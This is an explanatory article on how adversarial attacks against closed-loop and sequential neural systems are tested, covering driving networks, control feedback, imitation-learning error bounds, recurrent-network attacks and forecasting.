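# Testbeds for adversarial attacks on closed-loop and sequential neural systems

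## What is being tested, and the terms needed

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a deliberate, usually small change to its input that pushes the output in a direction the attacker wants. Much of the early work concerned image classifiers, which take one picture and return one label. Other networks act over time, such as those that steer cars, play games, move robot arms or carry out tasks on a computer, and each output can change the next input. To try an attack, researchers use a *testbed*, which consists of the task, the network under attack, the simulator or dataset that supplies its inputs, and the rule for scoring the result. How much a successful attack proves depends heavily on the testbed, particularly on whether the network's outputs affect its later inputs.

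### One changed image

*UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from driving. A network takes a camera image and predicts a steering angle. For the original image, it predicts 0.1°, almost straight ahead. An attack then shifts the pixel values by at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, too little for a person to notice, and the prediction becomes 21°.

The number establishes how the network answered that one image, but almost nothing about driving, because no car turned. Zhang and colleagues used recorded videos, in which the next frame is the same whether the network answered 0.1° or 21°. In a moving car, the next image would come from a slightly different position. The network might then correct the error, or the error might grow with every frame.

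An *open-loop test* uses fixed or recorded inputs, while in a *closed-loop test* the victim's outputs affect the inputs it receives later. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for driving, where an open-loop test compares predictions with a recorded expert's and a closed-loop test puts the driving system into a simulation that responds to it. A *sequential task*, one whose input arrives over time, can be tested either way. For example, a test on a recorded video is open-loop even though the input is sequential.

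### Victim, budget, access and score

The *victim* is the trained network under attack, or the system that contains it. A driving system may include other sensors and a safety controller, so an error at the network's output (a component-level result) may not change the car's behaviour (a system-level result).

The *perturbation*, δ, is the change the attacker makes, and the *budget* limits its size, number or timing. For images, the usual size limit is that no pixel value may change by more than ε, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Values of ε can be compared only when the pixel values are on the same scale. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fooled an image classifier with an ε of 0.007, which was one brightness level of an 8-bit image after the classifier had rescaled its input. The ε of 2 in the steering example is two brightness levels, so that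 budget is only twice as large, although the raw numbers differ by a factor of several hundred. Attackers can also change things other than the input. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) separate attacks on what the victim observes from attacks on the environment's dynamics, for example on the speed of surrounding cars or on the steering command after the victim has issued it.

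*White-box* access means complete knowledge of the victim, including its weights. *Black-box* access covers several weaker positions. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) mention attackers with a limited number of queries, attackers who see the predicted probabilities or only the predicted class, and attackers who hold the training data. An attacker who cannot query the victim can still prepare a perturbation on a substitute network and hope it also works on the victim, which is one case of *transfer*. Carlini and colleagues note that a defence that holds against white-box attackers also holds against black-box ones, but that the reverse does not follow. An attack that works with black-box access also works with white-box access, but one that needs white-box access may fail without it. The 21° result came with white-box access, so it does not show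 what an attacker without the weights could do.

The *attack success rate* is the share of trials that meet a stated success condition. For a classifier, the condition can be as simple as a wrong label. A steering angle has no natural boundary between success and failure, so the researcher has to pick a threshold. Zhang and colleagues tried four thresholds on a driving network called CILRS, using the same attack and videos each time. The attack moved the predicted angle to the right by more than 3.5° on 96.3% of frames, by more than 14° on 89.5%, by more than 21° on 76.5% and by more than 28° on 45.4%. A success rate for steering is therefore incomplete without its threshold. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that success rates from attackers with different abilities or aims measure different risks and cannot be compared directly.

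Closed-loop tests need two more words. A *rollout* is one complete run of the victim in its environment, from start to finish. At step t the environment is in some state s_t, the victim receives an observation x_t of that state and takes an action a_t, and the environment moves to s_{t+1} and pays a reward r_t. The *return* is the total reward over the rollout:

$$R = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less; with γ = 1 the return is the plain sum of rewards. For an attacker, lowering the return is a different problem from causing a large error at a single step, because many errors reduce the return little or not at all.

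### Two ways to compute a perturbation

The standard white-box methods both begin with a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the output of a network with weights θ on input x moves away from the correct output y. After training has adjusted θ to make the loss small, the attacker keeps θ fixed and adjusts x to make the loss large. For a steering network, the attacker can instead use a loss that grows as the predicted angle moves to the right. The gradient ∇ₓL is the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases.

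The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Every pixel value moves by the full ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The explanation for why such a crude step works assumes a linear model. If the output is a weighted sum of n inputs and the weights have average magnitude m, the step changes the output by εmn. With 30,000 pixel values and an average weight magnitude of 0.01, moving each value by 0.01 changes the output by 3. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out in the sum, so a random perturbation is a useful control. The method finds the exact worst perturbation for a two-class linear classifier but only approximates it for a deep network, and the approximation is better the more linearly the network behaves within the budget.

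*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) replaces the single step with many small ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual yardstick. In its common form, with k counting the steps,

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size, S is the set of perturbations the budget allows, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. With a per-pixel limit, the projection clips any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to the limit. The attacker then recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats. Since the search may stop at a poor local maximum, the attacker usually restarts it from several random points within the budget.

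Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images from two standard classification datasets, and the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. The evidence covers small image classifiers and one fixed input at a time. The k in the formula counts rounds of calculation on a single image, not time steps in the victim's environment, so even a perfect PGD attack on frame 40 is optimized for that frame alone.

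PGD is still used against current driving planners, although it is slow and can require too much memory. *Off the Rails*, a 2026 paper on hijacking driving planners, reports 2 to 5 minutes of computation per recorded driving log when the attacker optimises each sample separately, and 15 to 20 minutes when the attacker optimises one patch over the whole log. For one planner, the experimenters had to cut the candidate trajectories from 100 to 4 while computing the attack because the full version did not fit in memory. These delays do not matter when the attacker works from a recording, but an attacker on a moving vehicle has to finish before the next control step, which comes every 0.05 seconds in the simulations of Sahu and colleagues.

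### Two loops

People use "closed-loop attack" to refer to two different loops. In one, the victim acts, its environment changes, and the victim receives a new input. In the other, the attacker tries something, observes the victim's response, and uses it to choose the next move. Either loop can be present without the other.

| | Fixed attack | Feedback-driven attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Open-loop victim** | A precomputed perturbation added to recorded images | A query-based search against a classifier |
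| **Closed-loop victim** | A fixed patch in a driving simulator | An adversary that reads the state at every step of the rollout |

Zhang and colleagues' attack belongs at the top left. They compute a *universal* perturbation, the same pattern applied to every frame of a clip, and measure how much the predictions change.

At the top right, the attacker submits an image to a classifier, reads the label or the probabilities, alters the image and submits it again. This requires no gradient; Schott and colleagues list random search and genetic algorithms among the methods. Only the attacker is in a loop, because the classifier's answer to one image doesn't influence the next image it receives.

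*Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) is an example of the bottom left. The attacker places a pattern in the simulated scene, choosing its shape to maximize the sum of the steering angles over the frames in which the pattern is visible. The pattern stays fixed while the car drives, and the car's steering determines what its camera records next.

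Schott and colleagues describe an adversary that receives the environment's state, the victim's observation and, for some kinds of attack, the victim's chosen action before it decides on each perturbation. Such an adversary need not plan ahead. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied FGSM to the inputs of game-playing networks during play. Each perturbation depended on the frame the victim had reached but targeted only the current decision. An attack that targets only the current decision is *myopic*. A *trained adversary*, by contrast, is an attacking policy that has learned over many rollouts to lower the victim's total return.

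### Feedback before the run and feedback during it

Designing a fixed attack can involve a lot of feedback from the victim. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) describes attack patterns that cause lane violations and crashes in the driving simulator CARLA. The search for these patterns uses Bayesian optimisation, which picks each new trial based on earlier results. The attacker therefore learns from the victim's responses during the search, but does not change the pattern during the test drive. The table classes this as a fixed attack because its columns refer to the rollout on which the researcher scores the attack.

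Feedback before deployment requires a copy of the victim, a substitute for it, or permission to send it queries. Feedback during the rollout requires a live channel through which the attacker can read the victim's situation and alter its input while it is running. Someone who can paint a road surface may have no live channel, while someone who has broken into the camera's data link may have one without having had a copy of the network to practise on. A trained adversary that reads the state typically needs both kinds of access, the first to learn and the second to act.

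An attacker with enough queries can keep trying variations of the same image on a classifier until one works, but a victim in a rollout moves on after each step. A researcher can reset a simulator and try again, while an attacker on a real road gets one attempt at each moment. An attack that depends on resets during the scored run therefore assumes an ability few real attackers have, and the researcher should state this assumption.

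### What a testable claim contains

Carlini and colleagues argue that a claim of robustness cannot be tested without a *threat model*, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The same is true of a claim that an attack works. For a victim that acts over time, it helps to split the threat model into six parts, which are filled in here for one test on recorded frames and one in a simulator.

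| Part of the claim | Zhang and colleagues | Sahu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | CILRS, a driving network | Interfuser, a driving system with several sensors and a safety controller |
| Access | White-box | No queries and no parameters |
| Budget | 2 of 255 levels per pixel value | Visible camera blur, with no ε limit |
| Timing | Every frame | Every 11th step, about twice a second |
| Success condition | Predicted angle moves right by more than a stated threshold | Driving score falls |
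| Clean baseline | Prediction on the unchanged frame | Score of 74.24 out of 100 |

The *clean baseline* is the victim's performance under the same conditions without an attack. Zhang and colleagues report a mean squared steering error of 0.0002 squared radians for CILRS on ordinary validation data, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.8°. Their attack produced an average shift of 29.2°, far larger than that error. For a second network, MotionTransformer, the ordinary error is about 2.6° and the average shift under attack was 3.5°. Both shifts count as positive results, but the second is not much larger than the network's ordinary error.

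In the simulator, an attack's effect has to be measured against the score without an attack. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. Interfuser scored only 74.24 without an attack, because it drove so cautiously, with needless stops, that it ran out of time. Under the blur attack in the table it scored 70.0, a loss of about 4 points, but assuming a perfect clean score would put the loss at 30. The clean run had no infractions, while in the attacked run the car finished the route but ran a red light, so the small drop in score doesn't show that the attack may have caused a dangerous infraction. Under a different attack, simulated electromagnetic interference of medium severity at every step, Interfuser scored 100, higher than with no attack. Sahu and colleagues report one score per setting, on a single 1,130-metre route, and note that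 the simulator has some randomness, so neither the red light nor the perfect score can be confidently attributed to the attacks.

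## How feedback changes the effect of a perturbation

In a closed loop, the steps after an attack may correct the error it caused, add to it, or take the system to a state from which it can't recover. The outcome depends on the victim and its environment together, whereas an open-loop test, which uses fixed inputs, involves only the victim. In a control problem whose state is a single number, which can be solved by hand, the open-loop test ranks two victims in the wrong order.

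### A controller that looks safer than it is

Let x(t) be a system's distance from its target at step t. A controller reads x and applies an action u, and the system moves according to

$$x(t+1) = 1.2\,x(t) + u(t)$$

With no action, the distance grows by 20% per step, much as a tilted pole leans further and further. The attacker adds δ to the controller's reading, with |δ| ≤ ε, and the controller pushes back in proportion to what it reads:

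$$u(t) = -k\,\big(x(t)+\delta(t)\big)$$

The number k is the controller's gain. This controller stands in for a neural network, whose output also changes roughly in proportion to a small enough change in its input.

An open-loop test holds x fixed and compares the action with and without the attack. The difference is at most kε, which is 0.7ε for k = 0.7 and 0.3ε for k = 0.3. By this measure the controller with k = 0.3 is less than half as sensitive. To see what happens in the loop, substitute the action into the equation for the system:

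$$x(t+1) = (1.2-k)\,x(t) - k\,\delta(t)$$

Each step now multiplies the existing distance by 0.5 when k = 0.7 and by 0.9 when k = 0.3. Suppose the attacker always subtracts ε, so that the reading is always too low. Starting from zero, x rises towards a value x\* at which it stops changing. That value satisfies x\* = (1.2 − k)x\* + kε, so

$$x^* = \frac{k\,\varepsilon}{k-0.2}$$

The lasting error is 0.7ε/0.5 = 1.4ε for k = 0.7 and 0.3ε/0.1 = 3ε for k = 0.3. For these gains, no other sequence of perturbations within the budget takes x further from zero, because a larger x at one step always leads to a larger x at the next. The controller that looked safer on fixed inputs ends up more than twice as far from its target. Its low gain weakens its response to the attack, but also its correction of the resulting error. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*,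 similarly distinguishes an action error from a continuing tracking error for networks trained offline and then put in a control loop.

The length of the rollout also matters. After t steps the error is x\*(1 − (1.2 − k)^t). After five steps it is 1.36ε for k = 0.7 and 1.23ε for k = 0.3, so a five-step rollout would give the same order as the open-loop test. After six steps the errors are 1.38ε and 1.41ε, and the order stays reversed from then on.

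Feedback does not always reverse the open-loop ranking. Between k = 0.2 and k = 1.2, raising the gain increases the action error and reduces the lasting state error. Above 1.2, the factor 1.2 − k is negative, so the controller overshoots, and the attacker does best by switching the sign of δ at every step. With k = 1.7, the alternating attack raises the state error to as much as 1.7ε/(1 − 0.5) = 3.4ε, while under a constant δ the error settles at 1.13ε. Here the controller with the largest action error is also the worst in the loop. Whether the ranking holds therefore depends on the coefficient 1.2 in the system's equation, which plays no part in a test on fixed inputs.

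### Damping and accumulation

Suppose the attacker perturbs one reading by −ε and then stops. The state moves by kε, and feedback then shrinks this error, which is called *damping*. The error remaining t steps later is 0.7ε × 0.5^t for k = 0.7 and 0.3ε × 0.9^t for k = 0.3. It falls below 1% of the original displacement after 7 steps for k = 0.7 and after 44 steps for k = 0.3.

If the attacker perturbs every reading, each new error arrives before the earlier ones have faded, and they add up. This is *accumulation*, and the total is a geometric series:

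$$k\varepsilon\,\big(1 + a + a^2 + \dots\big) = \frac{k\varepsilon}{1-a}, \qquad a = 1.2-k$$

The series multiplies the displacement from one perturbation by 2 when a = 0.5 and by 10 when a = 0.9, which again gives 1.4ε and 3ε. The accumulated displacement is bounded here because every contribution fades. Error can also accumulate in states other than position, such as an object tracker's estimate or the text in a language model's context.

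The timing part of the budget can also reverse the ranking. If the attacker may perturb only one reading in ten, the state error peaks at about 0.70ε for k = 0.7 and 0.46ε for k = 0.3, so the low-gain controller does better. Its slow damping does the most harm when the attacker can keep perturbing the readings.

With k = 0.1, the factor is 1.1, so the effect of a single perturbation keeps growing after the attack ends. This controller has the best open-loop score of the three, with an action error of 0.1ε, and a clean rollout that starts exactly at zero stays at zero, so neither test reveals this growth.

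### Failure that outlasts the attack

Real motors and brakes have limits, so suppose the action u must lie between −1 and 1. The strongest correction for a positive x is then u = −1, which gives x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 1. This is smaller than x(t) only if x(t) is below 5. Past 5, the excess over 5 grows by at least 20% per step whatever the controller does, even if the attack has ended. The same holds below −5. Similarly, a car that is closer to an obstacle than its braking distance cannot stop in time, whatever its controller does.

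An attack causes this *irrecoverable failure* when the lasting error would exceed 5. For k = 0.7, the lasting error is 1.4ε, so failure starts at about ε = 3.57. For k = 0.3, it is 3ε, so failure starts at about ε = 1.67. The limit on the action also restrains the attacker. At ε = 3.57 and k = 0.7, the first action would be 2.5, but the limit cuts it to 1. This slows the growth of x but does not change the threshold, because holding x just below 5 takes an action just inside the limit.

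At ε = 2, the state settles at 2.8 with k = 0.7. With k = 0.3, it moves toward 6 and passes 5 at step 18. If the attacker stops after 17 perturbations, x is 4.9994 and the controller brings it back, very slowly at first. If the attacker stops after 18, x is 5.10 and keeps growing. A score based on action error would not reveal this, because the attack shifts the requested action by 0.6 at every step. The shift in the applied action shrinks once x passes 3.33, because the limit would cut the unattacked action to −1, and it is only about 0.1 at the eighteenth perturbation. On an unstable system such as this one, an attacker may also be able to keep the readings looking ordinary while the state drifts away.

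| Gain k | Factor per step | Action error on a fixed input | Lasting state error, no action limit | Budget at which failure starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7ε | 1.4ε | 3.57 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3ε | 3ε | 1.67 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1ε | Grows without limit | Any above 0 |

### When a measurement on fixed inputs is enough

The same calculation works for larger systems that have a suitable form of stability. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, define it by comparing two runs of one system, x and x′, with different actions u and u′. The system is stable in their sense if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that

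$$\|x(t+1)-x'(t+1)\| \le C\rho^{t}\,\|x(1)-x'(1)\| + \sum_{j=1}^{t} C\rho^{\,t-j}\,\|u(j)-u'(j)\|$$

Here the controller is part of the system, so the attack appears as an error added to its action. The term with x(1) describes how an initial difference decays, and the sum describes how action errors accumulate. If no action error is larger than e, the sum can't exceed Ce/(1 − ρ). With C = 1, this bound is 1.4ε for ρ = 0.5 and e = 0.7ε, as in the example, and 3ε for ρ = 0.9 and e = 0.3ε.

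The inequality holds for any action errors, whether they come from noise, poor training or an adversary. An open-loop test can therefore bound the closed-loop damage if the experimenter knows C and ρ for the victim in its environment, and e at every state the attack can reach. For the linear controller, e is the same at every state. But a neural network may be steady on recorded inputs and very sensitive on slightly different ones, and a recording of normal operation contains few of these sensitive states. The bound must also be smaller than the distance to any point of no return. In the example with limited actions, the inequality fails beyond 5.

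### How errors grow with the length of a task

The same problem occurs without an attacker in imitation learning, where a network learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out that supervised learning usually assumes training and test inputs come from the same distribution, and that this assumption fails here because the learned policy influences its own future inputs.

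*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states the resulting theorem for a task of T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. If the learned policy picks a different action from the expert's with average probability η on the states the expert visits, its expected total cost is at most the expert's plus T²η. This is because about Tη mistakes occur along the expert's path, and each can lead to states the network never trained on, where it may incur the maximum cost on each of up to T remaining steps.

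The bound is tight, because on some tasks the extra cost does grow with T². Ross and colleagues cite an example from Kääriäinen (2006), in which a network predicts a sequence and receives its own previous output as input. With an error rate of 0.001 and a sequence of 100 steps, their formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes. If the network always received the correct previous output, as it did in training, the expected number would be 0.1. The formula matches a process in which one wrong output makes every later output wrong until a second mistake flips it back.

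Another of their theorems gives slower growth. It uses η, the mistake rate on the states that the learned policy itself visits, which must be measured in a closed-loop test. If one wrong action followed by expert control adds at most u to the total cost, the extra cost is at most uTη. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays roughly constant and the bound grows linearly in T. When a mistake can't be undone, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic. In the scalar example, an action error of 1 adds a total distance of 1/(1 − a) over all later steps, which is 2 for k = 0.7 and 10 for k = 0.3.

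### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Counting mistakes works for a network that chooses between a few buttons, but a steering angle almost never equals the expert's exactly. The mistake rate is then close to 1 however small the differences are, and T²η exceeds the largest possible cost. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore measure the size of the error instead, and prove that it can grow exponentially.

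Their main theorem covers a learner that has only recordings of the expert, doesn't know the system's dynamics and can't experiment. It assumes that the expert and the dynamics are smooth and deterministic, and that the system satisfies the stability inequality both on its own and under the expert's control. The learned policy has to be smooth and depend only on the current state, and any randomness in it has to be the same in every state. Under these conditions, there are families of tasks on which a learner can reduce its error on the expert's states to some small η, up to a constant, but every learner of this kind has an extra cost at least proportional to 1.05^T η on at least one task in the family. For T = 100, the factor 1.05^T is about 130. The growth stops at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The theorem doesn't establish how common such tasks are.

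The proof uses two systems that look identical in the recordings because the expert's data all lie on one axis. Off that axis, the learned policy has some gain a. With one choice of the construction's parameter, each step multiplies an off-axis error by 1.5 + a in one system and by a − 0.875 in the other. These factors differ by 2.375, so no value of a puts both between −1 and 1, and errors grow in at least one system. The controller with k = 0.1 has the same problem, but here the learner cannot tell from its data which gains make errors grow.

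Simchowitz and colleagues also ran a version of this construction. During training, the imitator's error on held-out recordings fell, but it performed worse in rollouts. Random actions eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system was stable without control. The construction is deliberately hard, but it shows that a better open-loop score does not always mean better closed-loop behaviour.

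If the system is unstable without control, the growth factor can reach 2^T, and no learning algorithm or policy avoids this, even one that uses the whole history. The theorem requires a state with at least 43 dimensions for a task of 100 steps, so it doesn't cover the scalar example. However, ordinary imitation avoids exponential growth if the expert stabilises the system, the recordings spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, and the training error is small enough.

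*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) obtains 2^T under simpler conditions. In its setting, a change in the state or the action moves the next state by no more than the size of the change, and a change in the state moves the policy's action by no more than that size. If the state is off by d, the action can be off by d + η, where η is the network's error, and the next state by 2d + η. The error can therefore double at every step. If the action instead sets a robot arm's next position directly, the old state no longer affects the next one except through the action, and the next error is only d + η. The state error then grows by η per step, and its sum over the task grows with T². The same network error can thus have very different effects depending on what the action controls.

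The effect of a perturbation also depends on how often the victim reads its input. Many robot policies use *action chunking*, predicting several actions at once and carrying them out without reading new input. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that sufficiently long chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially when the system is stable without feedback. Long chunks would be a poor choice in the scalar example, where errors grow by 20% for every step without a correction. For systems that need feedback, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues instead add noise to the expert's actions during recording, so that the data include recoveries from small errors. Such recordings should also suit open-loop attack tests better, since they contain some of the displaced states that an attack would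 produce.

### When an adversary picks the errors

All these imitation theorems concern errors that remain after learning. They assume a limit on the error in the victim's output, while an attacker's budget limits the change to its input. A small error η on clean data does not limit how far a perturbation of size ε can move the output.

An adversary can also give every error the same sign, so that the errors accumulate. Suppose instead that δ in the scalar example is +ε or −ε at random, independently at each step. Many of the errors then cancel, and the standard deviation of the state settles at kε/√(1 − a²), which is 0.81ε for k = 0.7 and 0.69ε for k = 0.3. The low-gain controller is slightly better under random errors but more than twice as bad under a persistent attacker. A closed-loop test with random noise would therefore give the same wrong ranking as the open-loop test.

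If the perturbation depends only on the current state, the attacker and the victim together behave like a single, worse policy, and the T²η bound still applies, with the clean victim in the role of the expert. For a victim with discrete actions, η is then the share of states on clean runs at which the attack changes the action, which an open-loop test can measure. Over 100 steps the total cost can't exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if the attack changes fewer than 1% of the actions. An attack with an open-loop success rate of 5% could add no cost or make the victim fail completely.

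Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, prove a bound for adversaries directly. They also assume that the perturbation depends only on the current state, and they allow the adversary any perturbation within its budget. The loss of expected return, from whatever state the run begins, is at most

$$2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\; D_{\max}$$

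Here γ is the discount factor, R_max is the largest reward in absolute value, and D_max is the largest change that any permitted perturbation makes to the victim's action probabilities in any state. The change is measured in total variation distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for no overlap. This bound needs the maximum over all states, including those that only an attack would reach, whereas learning theorems can use an average over the states in the data. Because a recording may miss the states where the change is largest, it can give only a lower bound on D_max.

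With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of D_max is about 19,800 R_max, but the return can't fall by more than 200 R_max. The bound is therefore informative only when D_max is below about 1%. It gives no information for a deterministic controller with continuous actions, because any change in action, however small, makes the total variation distance 1. The stability inequality is more useful in that case because it accounts for the size of the change and how quickly its effect fades.

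## Testing on recorded sequences

A recording fixes every input before the test begins, but an early perturbation can still affect later outputs if the victim has a memory. A *recurrent neural network* reads one input at a time and keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state h, which it updates at every step:

$$h(k+1) = f\big(h(k), x(k)\big), \qquad y(k) = g\big(h(k)\big)$$

The first equation has the same form as the scalar control system in the previous section, so errors can fade, accumulate or grow inside the network. A recording is enough to measure this, but not to measure what happens when the output y(k) changes a later input.

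| Task | Input at each step | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Image read row by row | 28 pixels, for 28 steps | Which digit it is |
| Activity recognition | Nine readings from worn motion sensors | One of six activities |
| Frequency discrimination | One value of a sine wave, for 100 steps | One of two ranges of period |
| Voice commands | Sound samples, 16,000 per second | One of ten words |
| Film reviews | One word | Positive or negative |
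| Forecasting | One or more measurements | The next value or values |

In some of these tasks, the whole input exists before the victim starts running. A camera captures a picture all at once, and reading it row by row is only a convenient exercise. A film review is complete before anyone classifies it, so an attacker can edit the first word based on the last. Sensor signals, speech and meter readings, however, arrive while the victim is running.

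### The causal rule

For an input that arrives over time, an attack is realistic only if the perturbation at time t uses no input from after t. Such an attack is *causal*. Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the rule with a delay d for computing and emitting the perturbation r:

$$r_t = g(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_{t-d-1})$$

The attacker's position determines the latest input they can use. An attacker who intercepts each sensor reading and passes on an altered copy can use x_t itself, but one who plays noise over a person's voice can't, because the sound has already reached the microphone by the time they can react to it.

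Information from the future can also enter through the loss. The usual attack on a forecaster maximises the distance between the prediction and the true value, which the attacker would not know yet. The attacker can instead use the forecaster's prediction on the clean input as the reference. With squared error, the search must then start from a random perturbation, because with no perturbation the two predictions are equal and the gradient is zero. A simple check for either kind of leak is to replace everything after time t with other data and rerun the attack. The perturbation up to t should stay the same.

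### From whole sequences to real time

Early work did not follow this rule. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, *unrolled* the network, which means writing out one copy of it per time step, with each copy passing its hidden state to the next. The result has no loop, so the chain rule gives the effect of every input step i on every output step j:

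$$J[i,j] = \frac{\partial y(j)}{\partial x(i)}$$

They used these derivatives to pick replacement words in film reviews. In the sentence "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", replacing "I" with "Excellent" was enough to flip the label. The attack fooled the network on all 2,000 reviews, changing an average of 9.18 words per review out of an average of 71.06. Because the search kept replacing words until the label flipped, the number of changed words is more informative than the success rate. The reviews also came from the training set, on which the network had been 100% accurate, compared with 78.21% on new reviews. A second test, on a network that outputs a sequence, was only an illustration and had no success rate.

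Gong and colleagues studied attacks that must be made while the input is still arriving. The longer the attacker waits, the more of the input it has observed, but the less it can still change. The target model recognised one-second voice commands, and the attacker could add five 0.01-second bursts of noise. The researchers first searched each full training clip for good moments to place the bursts, then trained a recurrent network to predict those moments from only the part of the clip received so far.

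At the loudest setting, this causal attack changed the label on up to 43.5% of clips, against 90.5% for the best full-sequence search. Its bursts missed the moments chosen by the search by 0.1135 seconds on average, and the attacking network's prediction was still off by 0.1091 seconds when it was given the whole clip. Most of the timing error therefore came from imperfect imitation of the search, which suggests that causality does not explain the gap in success rates and that a better-trained causal attack might do considerably more damage. Gong and colleagues added the noise digitally and did not model how a room would weaken or distort it.

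### The recurrent network as a system to be steered

Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, dropped the imitation step. They treated the victim as a dynamical system and the perturbation as a control signal that steers its hidden state. For the analysis they made time continuous, with Δ a small constant:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = F(h, x+\delta) = \frac{f(h,x+\delta)-h}{\Delta}$$

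Let V(h) be a number that falls as the hidden state approaches the region for the correct class. The attacker wants V to rise, so at each step the attacker applies

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_x F(h,x)^{\top}\,\nabla_h V(h)\Big)$$

This resembles FGSM, except that it uses the gradient of the hidden state's next change instead of the gradient of the final loss. The attacker needs the weights, the current input and the current hidden state, and can get the hidden state by running a copy of the network on the same altered inputs. Earlier perturbations affect later ones because they change the hidden state at which later gradients are computed. The attack needs no future inputs, but it considers only the next step when choosing each perturbation.

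A second version runs a clean and an attacked copy of the network side by side and widens the gap e between their hidden states. The perturbation solves

$$\delta = \alpha\,B(t,e,\delta)^{\top} e$$

where B describes how strongly the input moves the state and α is a small constant. Because δ appears on both sides, the attacker has to iterate. Deka and colleagues prove that the gap keeps growing if the network's own dynamics already enlarge every small difference, much as the scalar system did with k = 0.1. That condition can't hold everywhere in a standard recurrent network, whose hidden values stay between −1 and 1 and leave no room for every gap to keep growing. A growing gap also does not guarantee a new label, so the evidence that the attack works has to come from experiments.

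To find out what the myopic attack misses, Deka and colleagues also posed an optimal control problem over the whole sequence, from time 0 to T:

$$\min_{\delta}\; -V(h(T)) + \int_0^T \delta(s)^{\top} R\,\delta(s)\,ds$$

subject to the equation for dh/dt. The first term rewards a final state far from the correct class, and the second charges for large perturbations, with R setting the price. This attacker plans ahead but has to know all the inputs in advance. On one sine wave, with a limit of 0.15, both attacks turned a correct answer with more than 99.8% confidence into a wrong one with more than 94%, and they changed sign at about the same times. Planning ahead gained little there, although one signal and a network with only two hidden values are slim evidence for larger victims.

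On handwritten digits read row by row, accuracy fell from 96% to 61.34% when the attack could change each pixel by at most 0.05, and to 29.76% when the limit was 0.1. At a limit of 0.3, accuracy was 10.29%, about the same as guessing. Against the activity recogniser, the attack changed the label on every recording of sitting and standing that it was tried on, but on only 20.97% of recordings of lying down. Making the network mistake another activity for lying was harder still and succeeded at most 5.77% of the time, probably because gravity pulls along a different axis of a worn sensor when the wearer lies down. An overall success rate on this dataset therefore depends heavily on the mix of activities.

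Iterative attacks are often too slow for live use, as with PGD against driving planners. *ROOM* (2022) describes two ways to avoid this delay for speech: a generator that produces the perturbation in a single pass, and AdvPulse, a universal sound perturbation optimised for varying start times. A live attacker also cannot undo a choice. In *Online Adversarial Attacks* (2021), n items arrive one at a time and the attacker must pick k of them to attack, deciding on each before seeing the next. With a good rule for picking items, the one-step FGSM sometimes appeared to transfer better than the stronger PGD.

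### Forecasts from a sliding window

A forecasting model typically takes a window of past values, predicts some future ones, and moves the window along by one step. With a window of 96 values, each measurement, such as a meter reading, appears in up to 96 windows but has only one value in the record. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, point out that the usual attacks treat each window separately and so give the same measurement many contradictory false values.

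Su and colleagues' attack adds up the gradients from all the windows that contain a measurement and applies a single change to that measurement. On data from electricity transformers, with each change limited to 10% of the original value, it raised the mean squared error of four forecasters by an average of 10.9%, compared with 4.6% for PGD. To make PGD obey the same constraint, they picked one of its contradictory values at random for each measurement, which probably weakened it more than optimising a single shared value would have.

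The attack is consistent but not causal. Some windows that contain the measurement at time t end later, and the loss compares their forecasts with true values up to 191 steps after t. With hourly data, the attacker would need to know the data almost eight days ahead.

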